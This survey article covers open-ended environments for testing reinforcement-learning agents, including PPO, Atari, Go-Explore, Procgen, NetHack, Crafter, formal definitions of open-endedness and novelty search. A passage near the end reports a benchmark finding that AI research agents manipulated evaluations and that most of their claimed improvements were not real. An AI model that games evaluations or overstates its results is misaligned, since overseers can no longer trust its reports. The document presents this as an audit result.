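# Open-Ended Environments for Evaluating Reinforcement-Learning Agents

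## Reinforcement learning and the environments that test it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by acting, observing the results and receiving a numerical reward. Researchers usually test such programs in simulated worlds, very often video games, because simulations run faster than real life and mistakes in them harm nobody. Open-ended environments are, roughly, simulated worlds varied enough that a learner can keep finding new things to learn. They came into wide use as tests around 2020, after experiments on fixed games had shown that a program could score well while learning very little that carried over to anything else.

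### Agents, rewards and returns

The *agent* is the learner, and the *environment* is the world it acts in. In one *environment step*, every agent acts once and the world updates once. The agent then receives an observation of the world and a numerical *reward*. An *episode* is a series of steps that ends when, for instance, the character dies or a time limit runs out, and then a new episode begins. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In most modern work, the policy is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each available action.

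The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses the standard definition, which comes to this:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2\, r_3 + \dots$$

Here $G$ is the return, $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's next action, $r_2$ is the reward for the action after that, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps later counts for almost nothing. This matters in long games, where planting a sapling may lead to a reward only hundreds of steps later. In benchmark tables, "return" often refers more loosely to the undiscounted total of an episode's rewards.

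Learning algorithms rely heavily on two further quantities. The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state, so a positive advantage means the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. Samvelyan gives the example of a self-driving car, which has cameras and sensors but no live picture of the entire city. Under *partial observability*, the latest observation is not enough to act on, so the agent needs *memory*. This is usually provided by a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step.

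### How PPO learns

The usual baseline algorithm on these benchmarks is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO runs the current policy in several copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps. With the help of a learned value function, it then estimates the advantage of each action the agent took. Next it adjusts the network over several passes through the same data, so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. Then it collects fresh experience and repeats the cycle. The risk lies in the repeated passes, which can push the policy far away from the one that gathered the data. PPO therefore computes the ratio $r$ between an action's new and old probability and maximises

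$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by raising the probability of a good action more than 20% in one round. Schulman and colleagues checked that the limit matters on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, largely because of a collapse on one task.

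PPO needs new experience for every round, so it uses many environment steps, and the speed of the simulator largely determines how long an experiment takes.

### What a benchmark adds to an environment

A benchmark consists of an environment, an *interaction budget* (the number of environment steps an agent may use for training), a metric, and a protocol that specifies details such as how many runs to average and which situations to test on. Changing the budget, metric, or protocol makes the same game a different test.

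Atari shows how much the step budget can affect results. The Arcade Learning Environment, a research interface to several dozen Atari 2600 games, was the standard benchmark of the 2010s. Its usual protocol allows 200 million steps per game, and *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) reports that running the whole suite five times takes more than 2,000 GPU-days. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Atari 100K, which keeps 26 of the games but allows only 100,000 steps on each, about two hours of play. An algorithm that learns slowly but eventually plays very well will score well under the large budget and poorly under the small one.

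### From fixed games to generated levels

Atari's more serious problem was that its games are nearly deterministic, so the same actions almost always lead to the same results. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) showed the consequences by applying an algorithm of the same name to Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. Standard algorithms had scored 2,500 or less, even after as many as 22 billion frames of play. The best methods that give the agent a bonus for novelty averaged around 11,500.

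Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, and treats two screens as the same situation if they match once shrunk to an 11-by-8 grey image. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the emulator, acts at random for 100 frames and adds any new situations to the archive. This phase uses no neural network. It produces a list of actions that works only if the game unfolds identically, so a second phase uses PPO to train a network that can cope with disturbance. Training starts near the end of a successful run and gradually moves the starting point back. The trained networks averaged 43,763 points, against 34,900 for human experts. A year later, the same group's *First return, then explore* (2020) reported that Go-Explore beat the average human on all eleven Atari games that the field still regarded as unsolved or especially hard to explore.

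Ecoffet and colleagues argued that the win was fair because most practical uses of reinforcement learning train in a simulator, and only the finished policy has to deal with chance. They tested their networks with random delays at the start and with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, objected that the method memorises routes and so overfits to the properties of the Atari benchmark. These positions are compatible. Go-Explore did what the benchmark rewarded, and its archive of rooms is useful in Montezuma's Revenge because the rooms are always the same. The benchmark had never required an agent to cope with a place it had not seen. Adding randomness alone would not have tested that ability, because a variant of Go-Explore described in 2020 returns to earlier situations with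 a trained policy and tolerates chance throughout training.

Procedural generation removes that regularity. A program uses random numbers to generate the world, from its layout to the positions of enemies, and can generate a new one for each episode. A *level* is one generated world, and its *world seed* is the number that determines it. (A *training seed* determines the randomness of one training run.) Researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others.

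The best evidence that agents need varied training levels comes from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games with generated levels. In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, much as in Atari, and became competent at the early ones. When the researchers shuffled the sequence at test time, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general. In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to do equally well on unseen levels. Küttler and colleagues saw the same pattern in NetHack, a much more complicated game, where the gap became narrow at about 1,000 training seeds.

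### Rich worlds and simple ones

Generated levels keep agents from relying on memorisation, but they do not by themselves make a game deep. By 2021 researchers could choose among several generated worlds that differed greatly in how much there was to learn.

Minecraft was one of the richer environments. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) made the game available to researchers through Project Malmo, a Microsoft platform that gives an agent varied 3D worlds. Hafner wrote that the game was too complex for the methods of the time, ran slowly, required Java and a window server, and had no agreed way to score agents.

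The NetHack Learning Environment is built on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The player descends through more than 50 generated levels, fetches an amulet and escapes through five very hard final levels. Human players often need years to win once. The agent chooses among 93 actions and receives a *symbolic observation*, an array of labelled quantities instead of an image. Küttler and colleagues proposed to call the environment solved when an agent wins ten games in a row on unseen seeds. Until then, they recommended comparing agents by in-game score over 1,000 unseen episodes, though they noted that experts can win with a deliberately tiny score. They trained their own agents for a billion steps. With the best character type, the agents reached dungeon level 5.4 on average and scored around 750 points, whereas winning human scores typically start in the low hundreds of thousands. *Syllabus*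 (2024) still ranked NetHack among the hardest benchmarks for agents that learn by playing. Such agents trailed both hand-written bots and agents trained to imitate recorded games.

Hafner built Crafter as a small, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 cells. The agent sees only a window nine cells wide and seven high, so it has to remember where the lakes and the iron were. It must eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies and skeletons for up to 10,000 steps. There are 22 *achievements*, milestones that each give a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches them in an episode. The agent also receives a reward of 0.1 for regaining health and a penalty of 0.1 for losing it. Some achievements form long chains. To collect a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires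 stone, which the agent can mine only with a wooden pickaxe.

The budget is one million steps, and the score is a kind of geometric mean over the $N = 22$ achievements:

$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\Big) - 1$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$. The logarithm favours breadth. Finding a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of never adds 0.69 to the sum, while collecting wood in 95% of episodes instead of 90% adds about 0.05. The choice can reverse a ranking: in Hafner's first results the algorithm Rainbow collected more reward than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but got the lower score (4.3% against 4.6%), though neither gap is large next to the spread between runs. Human experts scored 50.5%, and the best agent, DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world and trains inside it, scored 10.0%.

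Procgen and MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, were among the simpler environments. Procgen's designers wanted ordinary algorithms to make progress, so by default its games need little memory and no special exploration method. Küttler and colleagues thought such environments were too shallow for long-term research because they contain so few kinds of objects and interactions.

### The price of a billion steps

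Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) later introduced a much faster successor to Crafter in *Craftax*. They described the choice as one between worlds that were too slow (Crafter, NetHack, Minecraft) and worlds that were too simple (MiniGrid, Procgen). They timed four of these on one desktop machine with a high-end consumer graphics card, using the number of parallel copies that gave the best speed. The last column of the table comes from dividing their figures.

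| Environment | Environment steps per second | Time for one billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 7,638 | 1.5 days |
| NetHack | 5,628 | 2 days |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 7 days |
| Minecraft (MineRL package) | 133 | 87 days |

The times in the first three rows include learning, but the Minecraft time does not. The team could not get any learning algorithm to run there and used random actions instead, so the true time would be even longer.

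These numbers only partly fit the division into slow environments and simple ones. Procgen was barely a third faster than NetHack, and Küttler and colleagues had found NetHack slightly faster in a 2020 laptop test of the bare simulators. They had presented NetHack as both complex and fast. Training took a long time because an agent needed many steps before anything interesting happened. At two days per run, ten training seeds of a single algorithm take nearly three weeks on one machine, before any tuning.

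Crafter avoided those computing demands by capping training at a million steps, which take about ten minutes at the speed in the table. Hafner argued that with a larger cap, the benchmark would end up comparing computing power instead of algorithms. Matthews and colleagues replied that the cap had turned Crafter into a test of how quickly an agent learns from little data, which made it poorly suited to studying behaviour that emerges only after long exploration. Both descriptions are accurate, and between roughly 2021 and 2023 a group without a computing cluster had to choose between long training in a shallow world and short training in a deep one.

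## What makes an environment open-ended

Researchers who wanted environments that were both deep and fast usually called them *open-ended*. The term has a loose sense and a strict one, and many environments are open-ended only in the loose sense.

In its loose sense, "open-ended" describes a style of game. Matthews and colleagues use "open-ended dynamics" to mean procedurally generated worlds, skills that the agent acquires and then reuses, long gaps between an action and its reward, and continual learning. They see the Minecraft platforms, NetHack and Crafter as attempts at such worlds. The strict sense concerns what a system keeps producing over time, and comes from artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems, often in software. In that field's simulations, evolution kept settling into fixed points or cycles, while the evolution of real organisms kept producing new forms.

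### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) expresses the strict sense as a formula. A *system* produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as game levels, trained policies or aircraft designs. An *observer* watches the sequence and keeps a statistical model of it. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the error of that prediction.

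The system is *novel* to the observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact. Somewhere after it comes another that this observer would predict even worse. The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

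A system is learnable if an observer who has seen more of the earlier sequence predicts the same artifact better. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the randomness in the system.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads another research lab's papers in order. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, yet each paper makes the next ones easier to follow. They credit the idea to the artificial-life researcher Lisa Soros, who remarked that an open-ended system surprises its observers "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

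Learnability is a much stricter condition than novelty. Novelty only requires a more surprising artifact to arrive eventually, so it allows long stretches without one. The error does not need to grow without limit. For example, an error of $1-1/(T-t+1)$ approaches 1 without reaching it and satisfies both conditions, so a system can qualify with surprises that barely increase. Learnability requires every extra artifact to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single irrelevant item violates it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this is strict and suggest a softer version, in which extra history may fail to help with some small probability $\delta$.

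### Two noisy televisions

Three made-up error functions show that one condition can hold without the other. In the table's second column, the observer stays at $t=2$ and predicts later and later artifacts. In the third column, the observer predicts artifact 7 after seeing more and more.

| Error $\ell(t,T)$ | $t=2$; $T=5,6,7$ | $T=7$; $t=2,3,4$ | Novel | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T-t$ | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | yes | yes |
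| $1/t$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | no | yes |
| $T$ | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | yes | no |

With $T-t$, the distant future is always harder to predict than the near future, and experience always improves prediction, as in an open-ended system.

The error $1/t$ behaves like the error in predicting a television that shows only random static. This noisy television is a standard problem in research on exploration, because an agent rewarded for every surprise will watch static forever, never able to predict the next frame. Hughes and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at averages. The static is learnable because the observer gradually learns that every pixel is uniformly random, and its error shrinks towards the part that nobody could remove. The static is not novel, because frame one million is then no harder to predict than frame one hundred.

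Now suppose someone uses a remote control to switch the television, at intervals, to an arbitrary new channel unrelated to the others. Each change may surprise the observer, but having watched the old channels does not help predict the next one. This roughly matches the third row, where the error never falls as $t$ grows. The television strictly meets the novelty condition only if later channels keep getting stranger on average. If all the channels come from one common pool, the average error soon levels off and the television fails that condition too. In both cases it is not open-ended, because watching more channels does not make later ones easier to predict.

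### What depends on the observer

The same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. If a system designs aircraft, a mouse might find every design new but learn nothing from them. An engineering student would find the designs both new and instructive, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them. The observer also determines what counts as interesting by choosing the error function. For example, a student reading a lab's papers tries to predict their methods and ignores their fonts.

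That freedom could make the definition empty, so Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the error function in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's output, make up an interesting sequence and declare the system open-ended. With the observer fixed, people can test or prove the claim that a system is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues consider it an open question whether all reasonable observers would agree on which systems are open-ended.

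Observers also have limited time. Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely open-ended* with time horizon $\tau$ if the conditions hold for $t$ and $T$ below $\tau$, and *infinitely open-ended* if they hold however large $\tau$ is. Taken literally, the novelty condition cannot hold in a finite window, because nothing after the most surprising artifact in the window can be more surprising. In practice, the test is whether surprise is still rising at the end of the window.

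Hughes and colleagues use the example of AdA, a DeepMind agent that trains on a vast family of generated 3D tasks, with an automatic curriculum that picks tasks it can learn from. A person trying to predict what the agent will be able to do next keeps seeing new abilities. Hughes and colleagues judge that the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, which makes AdA finitely open-ended with a horizon of that length. They attribute the leveling off to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network, and think that with ten times the computing power AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. Their judgment is based on another team's published training curves, and nobody measured an observer's prediction error.

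The observer's limits can also set the horizon over which an environment is open-ended. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a well-chosen order will find it open-ended until their memory fills up. They then forget earlier material, such as what a derivative is, so the article on the chain rule gets harder instead of easier, and learnability fails although Wikipedia has not changed.

### Definitions that look elsewhere

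Ten years earlier, Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, had approached the problem from the side of causes. They proposed four conditions that an evolving world must meet:

1. Individuals must pass some non-trivial test, a *minimal criterion*, before they can reproduce. On Earth, the test is building a working reproductive apparatus.
2. New individuals must create new ways of passing the test. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
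3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured creatures, to test their conditions for open-endedness. Each creature starts at the centre and gets one chance to plant itself, which works only in a spot that matches its own colours. Only creatures that plant successfully reproduce. Each planted creature adds colours to the world, which opens new spots for others. Evolution stagnated when Soros and Stanley removed one of their four conditions, but this was one experiment on one condition. They offered all four as hypotheses and left open whether meeting them would be enough.

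Hughes and colleagues present their definition as a generalisation of Soros and Stanley's conditions that also covers systems that do not evolve. Learnability replaces the minimal criterion, and novelty replaces the second and fourth conditions. The two accounts correspond only loosely, because Soros and Stanley list what a world needs to keep producing novelty, while Hughes and colleagues only check whether it does. The older list is more useful for building an environment. Soros and Stanley predict that a system cannot be open-ended if the ways of meeting its minimal criterion are fixed from the start. By analogy, that rules out Crafter, where the agent chooses freely what to do but the designer wrote the list of 22 achievements in advance.

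Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, gave a simpler definition. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something new to that observer. Because something new is always still to come, the process must produce infinitely many distinct things, so a finite set of goals cannot qualify.

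They are mainly interested in agents that receive a goal along with each observation, and they point out that trivial cases count as open-ended. Asking an agent to count to ever larger numbers, or to move ever closer to its top speed, gives an endless supply of new goals. To exclude such cases, they propose either an observer who accepts only substantially new goals or a requirement for new *kinds* of goals as well as new goals of the same kind. The prediction test of Hughes and colleagues excludes counting more neatly, because an observer who has understood the rule can predict the next number, so it is not novel.

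Neither definition involves getting better at anything. Sigaud and colleagues call this the main limitation of theirs, and Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise it against both. An agent could keep producing policies that are new and learnable to an observer without its reward ever going up. Zhu and Van Roy propose to ask how much an agent has to find out about the world in order to earn more. They work with *bandits*, the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action, gets a noisy reward, and faces the same choice again. Write $\theta$ for the unknown facts that determine the rewards and $A$ for the agent's choice. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level $\rho$ is

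$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho}\ \mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$$

where $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward of the choice and $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the choice reflects the facts. So $B_\rho$ is the least an agent must know in order to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first $T$ steps, grows at least in proportion to $T$.

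Most textbook bandits fail this test. With finitely many actions, identifying the best one takes at most the logarithm of their number in information, so the requirement stops growing. Infinitely many actions do not help if their payoffs are unrelated, because after $T$ tries the agent only has to know which of at most $T$ actions was best, and $\log T$ grows too slowly. Zhu and Van Roy give an example that passes, which can be pictured as an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the agent earns the sum of the values of the switches it turns on, plus noise. Only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on, but there are always more to discover. The agent's reward is limited if it never looks beyond the first thousand switches, but not if it widens its search at the right pace.

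Zhu and Van Roy's definition does not depend on an observer, as a benchmark designer would want. So far it covers only bandits, and they leave environments whose state changes to future work. Crafter would probably not count as open-ended under an extended version, because one can treat each complete strategy for an episode as a single action, and a game with finitely many actions, possible observations and steps has only finitely many strategies. That number is astronomically large, however, so this result would be little evidence that an agent will run out of things to learn in a real experiment.

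### Levels, policies and opponents

The definition of Hughes and colleagues gives different answers for the different things that happen around a simulator.

Suppose the artifacts are Crafter's generated worlds. Each is an independent draw from the same generator, so an observer who has seen $t$ of them expects the same prediction error on the next world as on the millionth one after it. Novelty therefore fails for every $t$, as it does for television static, and having more possible worlds would not change that. Stepney's (2025) survey, *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, describes open-ended adaptation as continual novelty in response to an open, changing environment, and a generator with fixed rules does not change. Procedural generation still keeps agents from memorising, but it does not make a sequence of levels open-ended.

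The answer can change if the levels respond to the learner, as in *unsupervised environment design* (UED), where an algorithm chooses or edits levels to suit the learner's current ability. POET, an evolutionary relative, trains a population of agents, pairs each with its own terrain, and lets the terrains mutate. Hughes and colleagues count the resulting pairs as open-ended because mutation keeps producing terrains that the observer did not expect, yet each mutation is small enough that a terrain's ancestors are good predictors of it. The process ends once the agents can solve every terrain the program can encode. *Enhanced POET* (2020) therefore introduced a richer way of encoding terrains. It also changed the novelty test, so that a terrain counts as new if it gives new information about how the agents' behaviours differ, regardless of its appearance.

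Copies of an agent's policy saved every few million steps form another sequence of artifacts. While the agent keeps acquiring skills, an observer who tries to predict what the next copy can do may find the sequence both novel and learnable, as with AdA. Once training converges, successive copies are nearly the same, so the sequence is no longer novel. In Crafter, an observer who cares only about which achievements a policy can unlock can see at most 22 new ones.

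Self-play, in which an agent trains against versions of itself, can keep the series going for longer because each improvement also makes the opponent harder. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with expert players as the observers. The program finds winning moves that professionals would rarely play, experts improve by studying them, and further training produces policies that beat those experts again. An oracle that already knows the perfect strategy, and predicts only how often the program would beat it, never finds anything in the series novel. An average player can learn from the program at first, but at some point cannot learn anything more from superhuman play.

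Go also shows that an open-ended series can leave large parts of a problem unexplored. Researchers later found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Hughes and colleagues conclude that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a system explores its whole problem. This matters for benchmarks because evaluators usually want to know which abilities a test covers, and they can't determine that from endless novelty in one part of a game.

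In all of these cases, the simulator needs a rule for picking levels, a learner, or an opponent before there is a series of artifacts to judge. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, calling an environment open-ended is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what the artifacts are, what produces them, and who observes them. The environment limits how long the series can last.

### Bounded open-endedness

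*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Alem, a benchmark in which teams of agents must coordinate in a world like Craftax's. A footnote defines "open-ended" as having a large, procedurally generated but finite space of goals, following the usage of Craftax-style benchmarks, and contrasts this with the unbounded novel goals of Hughes and colleagues. The weaker property could be called *bounded open-endedness*.

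A fixed list of achievements makes agents easier to score and compare. Tessera and colleagues report scores as a percentage of the maximum reward, but a world with unlimited goals has no maximum. Sigaud and colleagues observe that agents that invent their own goals may follow completely different curricula, which can leave no common basis for ranking them. A fixed list provides that basis, but it also limits how high an agent can score.

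An environment's ceiling is harmless while agents remain far below it. Soros and Stanley, who want unlimited complexity in principle, accept that every real system has some limit, if only the size of the universe. The interaction budget is a second limit. Matthews and colleagues, who objected to Crafter's small budget, hold that open-endedness should by definition not depend on a fixed number of samples. In a bounded world, agents can reach either limit first. If the strongest agents run out of goals before they run out of budget, they all get about the same score.

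### Can anyone measure it?

The definition of Hughes and colleagues suggests that, with a fixed observer, one could train a predictive model on the first $t$ artifacts, record its error on each later one, and repeat for larger $t$. Novelty would appear as error that rises for later artifacts at a fixed $t$, and learnability as error on a given artifact that falls as $t$ grows. Hughes and colleagues mention three kinds of observer that could predict or judge: people who rate novelty and learnability, language models in the same role, and a statistical model that learns from the artifacts as they arrive. They did not run such a test in that work.

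Each of these observers has a weakness. People are usually the observers that matter, but they are slow and forgetful. Language models are cheap to run, but their training data includes a great deal about Minecraft and NetHack, so it may already cover what would be new to a novice. A statistical model gives repeatable measurements, but only of the features someone chose as its inputs.

Sigaud and colleagues suggest counting the new goals that an agent discovers or masters over its life and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total grows at least as fast as a logarithm, but not if it levels off. In an experiment of practical length, however, slow logarithmic growth can look the same as a curve that is about to level off. They also describe an older, more practical test in which the agent first explores for a very long time without rewards or goals, and the experimenters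 then set it tasks drawn at random from the same environment. This allows fair comparisons between agents, though Sigaud and colleagues note that it does not truly test open-endedness.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) uses "open-ended" for research tasks such as improving a method whose best possible result nobody knows. The benchmark scores how well an AI agent handles evidence while it works on them. A program, helped by a language model, goes through the log of a run and links each claim the agent wrote down to the experiments that tested it. The scores reflect, for instance, how many of the agent's beliefs rest on results it had seen and how often it manipulated the evaluation. Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs over 12 tasks and found that only 16–29% of the improvements the agents claimed were real. The benchmark is useful for auditing research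 agents, but it does not test whether a system's products stay novel and learnable.

One component comes close to a novelty judge. The language model decides, by majority over three independent votes, whether a new idea differs substantially from what the run has already settled. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. The results also show roughly how consistent a language-model judge can be. Rescoring the same run changed its score by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and switching the judge model changed it by 0.08.

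Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who study artificial life, think it is better to study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness than to search for a measure of it. They argue that any measure rests on a model of how the system behaves, and that an open-ended system will eventually behave in ways the model doesn't cover. They looked at eight long runs of an artificial chemistry in which simulated molecules were in an arms race with parasites. General-purpose measures were only a starting point, and they had to devise new ones for the particular innovations that appeared.

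Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree, and their observer answers part of the objection because it keeps learning and its model changes with the system. But they require the observer to fix its error function beforehand, so the measurement will miss any innovation that the function does not capture. This is a serious problem for evolving chemistries but a much smaller one for the benchmarks in use, because a game's source code already determines everything that can happen in it, and a designer can list the goals in advance and count how many an agent reaches.

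## The argument for open-endedness as a research target

Researchers want to recognise open-endedness because many believe it leads to general intelligence, and some believe that nothing else will. They argue, roughly, that an agent becomes generally capable only if it keeps meeting new tasks, and that choosing one ambitious goal in advance is a poor way to find those tasks, because the steps that lead to a distant goal seldom look like progress towards it. They also argue that a system that surpasses people must keep producing things that people find new and can learn from. Since nobody can yet build such a system at full scale, they see small simulated worlds as a reasonable place to study how one might work. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for them varies considerably in quality.

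### An unending supply of tasks

The oldest argument comes from biology. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe evolution on Earth as a single run of one algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years, including human intelligence. Evolutionary programs, by contrast, typically run for a couple of days before they converge on a solution or get stuck. Stanley and colleagues suspect that the process of evolution may be easier to specify than its products. If so, a programmer could produce intelligence by programming the right process, without first understanding a brain.

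Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, turned the idea into a research programme. He proposes an *AI-generating algorithm* that learns as much as possible by itself. It would search for network architectures, learn its own learning rules and generate the environments in which it trains. In the usual approach, people invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will later assemble them. Clune thinks generating environments is the hardest and least studied of the three tasks, and that a fixed world limits what even a very good training method can teach. Self-play has produced excellent Go players, but no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

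Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) make the strongest form of the claim in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, arguing that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration keeps broadening what the agent can do. On a given set of tasks, they call one model more general than another if it performs acceptably on more of them and does at least as well on every task the other already handles. An *increasingly general intelligence* is a system that keeps improving in this sense. They argue that a dataset collected once cannot support such improvement because it never contains every relevant fact and goes out of date. Their example is a virtual assistant that learns from a fixed set of conversations and soon lacks information about new products or world events.

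The argument depends largely on its definition. If there are $n$ tasks in the set, the number a model can handle can rise at most $n$ times, so endless improvement requires an infinite set of tasks. The argument does not show that a model trained on a fixed collection will be too narrow for most purposes. Language models are a counterexample to that claim, since they acquired a very wide range of abilities from text that people had already written. Jiang and colleagues grant that such models can be impressively general, but argue that they will have blind spots wherever the data was missing or the world has since changed.

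That answer supports regular retraining on fresh data at least as well as it supports a machine that seeks out its own tasks. Jiang and colleagues reply that retraining methods do not specify which data to collect next. This is true, but people currently make that choice, often well. Someone or something has to keep finding new material, and whether a machine can do this better than its developers is an empirical question.

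The appeal to evolution has a similar gap. Evolution proves that an open-ended process can produce intelligence, using an amount of computation that Clune calls unfathomable, but not that other processes cannot. Clune accepts this. He expects the AI-generating route to produce intelligence first, though with high uncertainty. He thinks people should pursue both routes whichever is faster, partly because a simple algorithm that produced intelligence would teach us about our own origins.

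### When aiming at a goal gets in the way

A learning algorithm usually follows a score that measures closeness to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem *deceptive* if following that score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you must first push them together, which looks like the wrong direction.

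*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* states the general rule that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide the search. Clune cites Stanley and Lehman's extreme example of trying to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests, which would fail because every bacterium would score the same.

*Novelty search* is the remedy that Lehman and Stanley proposed. It is an evolutionary algorithm, so it keeps a population of candidates, picks some of them as parents, and makes altered copies. It differs from ordinary evolutionary algorithms in how it picks. The experimenter first decides how to summarise a candidate's behaviour as a short list of numbers. The algorithm then scores each candidate $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones:

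$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest behaviour. Candidates that do something unlike anything seen so far get more offspring. The goal plays no part except to stop the run once some candidate reaches it.

The standard demonstration of novelty search uses a simulated wheeled robot, steered by a small neural network, in a maze with a dead end just below the goal. If robots are scored by closeness to the goal, they usually drive into the dead end and stay there. Novelty search instead rewards robots for ending up in new parts of the maze. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, ran it 50 times, and every run produced a robot that reached the goal. When they scored robots by closeness, they needed 306 runs to get 50 successes, giving up on a run after 2,000 generations of 250 robots.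 The failed runs, about five in six, took some 128 million robot trials.

Critics say that rewarding novelty is just random or exhaustive search, because a maze has a limited number of places and some robot will eventually stumble on the goal if visiting new ones is rewarded for long enough. Lehman and Stanley answer that robots can only keep reaching new places by acquiring skills. At first, crashing into a nearby wall is new. Soon only a robot that avoids walls can do anything new, and after that only one that can get through doors.

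Velez and Clune tested that answer by moving the 50 successful robots to a maze with about five times the area, laid out so that a memorised route would run into a wall. The robots explored significantly more of it than randomly generated networks, including random networks with the same number of neurons. Starting further evolution from these robots also helped it find new goals. But the robots that had succeeded under the ordinary score transferred just as well. Novelty search was much more reliable at producing a robot that solved the original maze, but there is no sign that its robots explored better.

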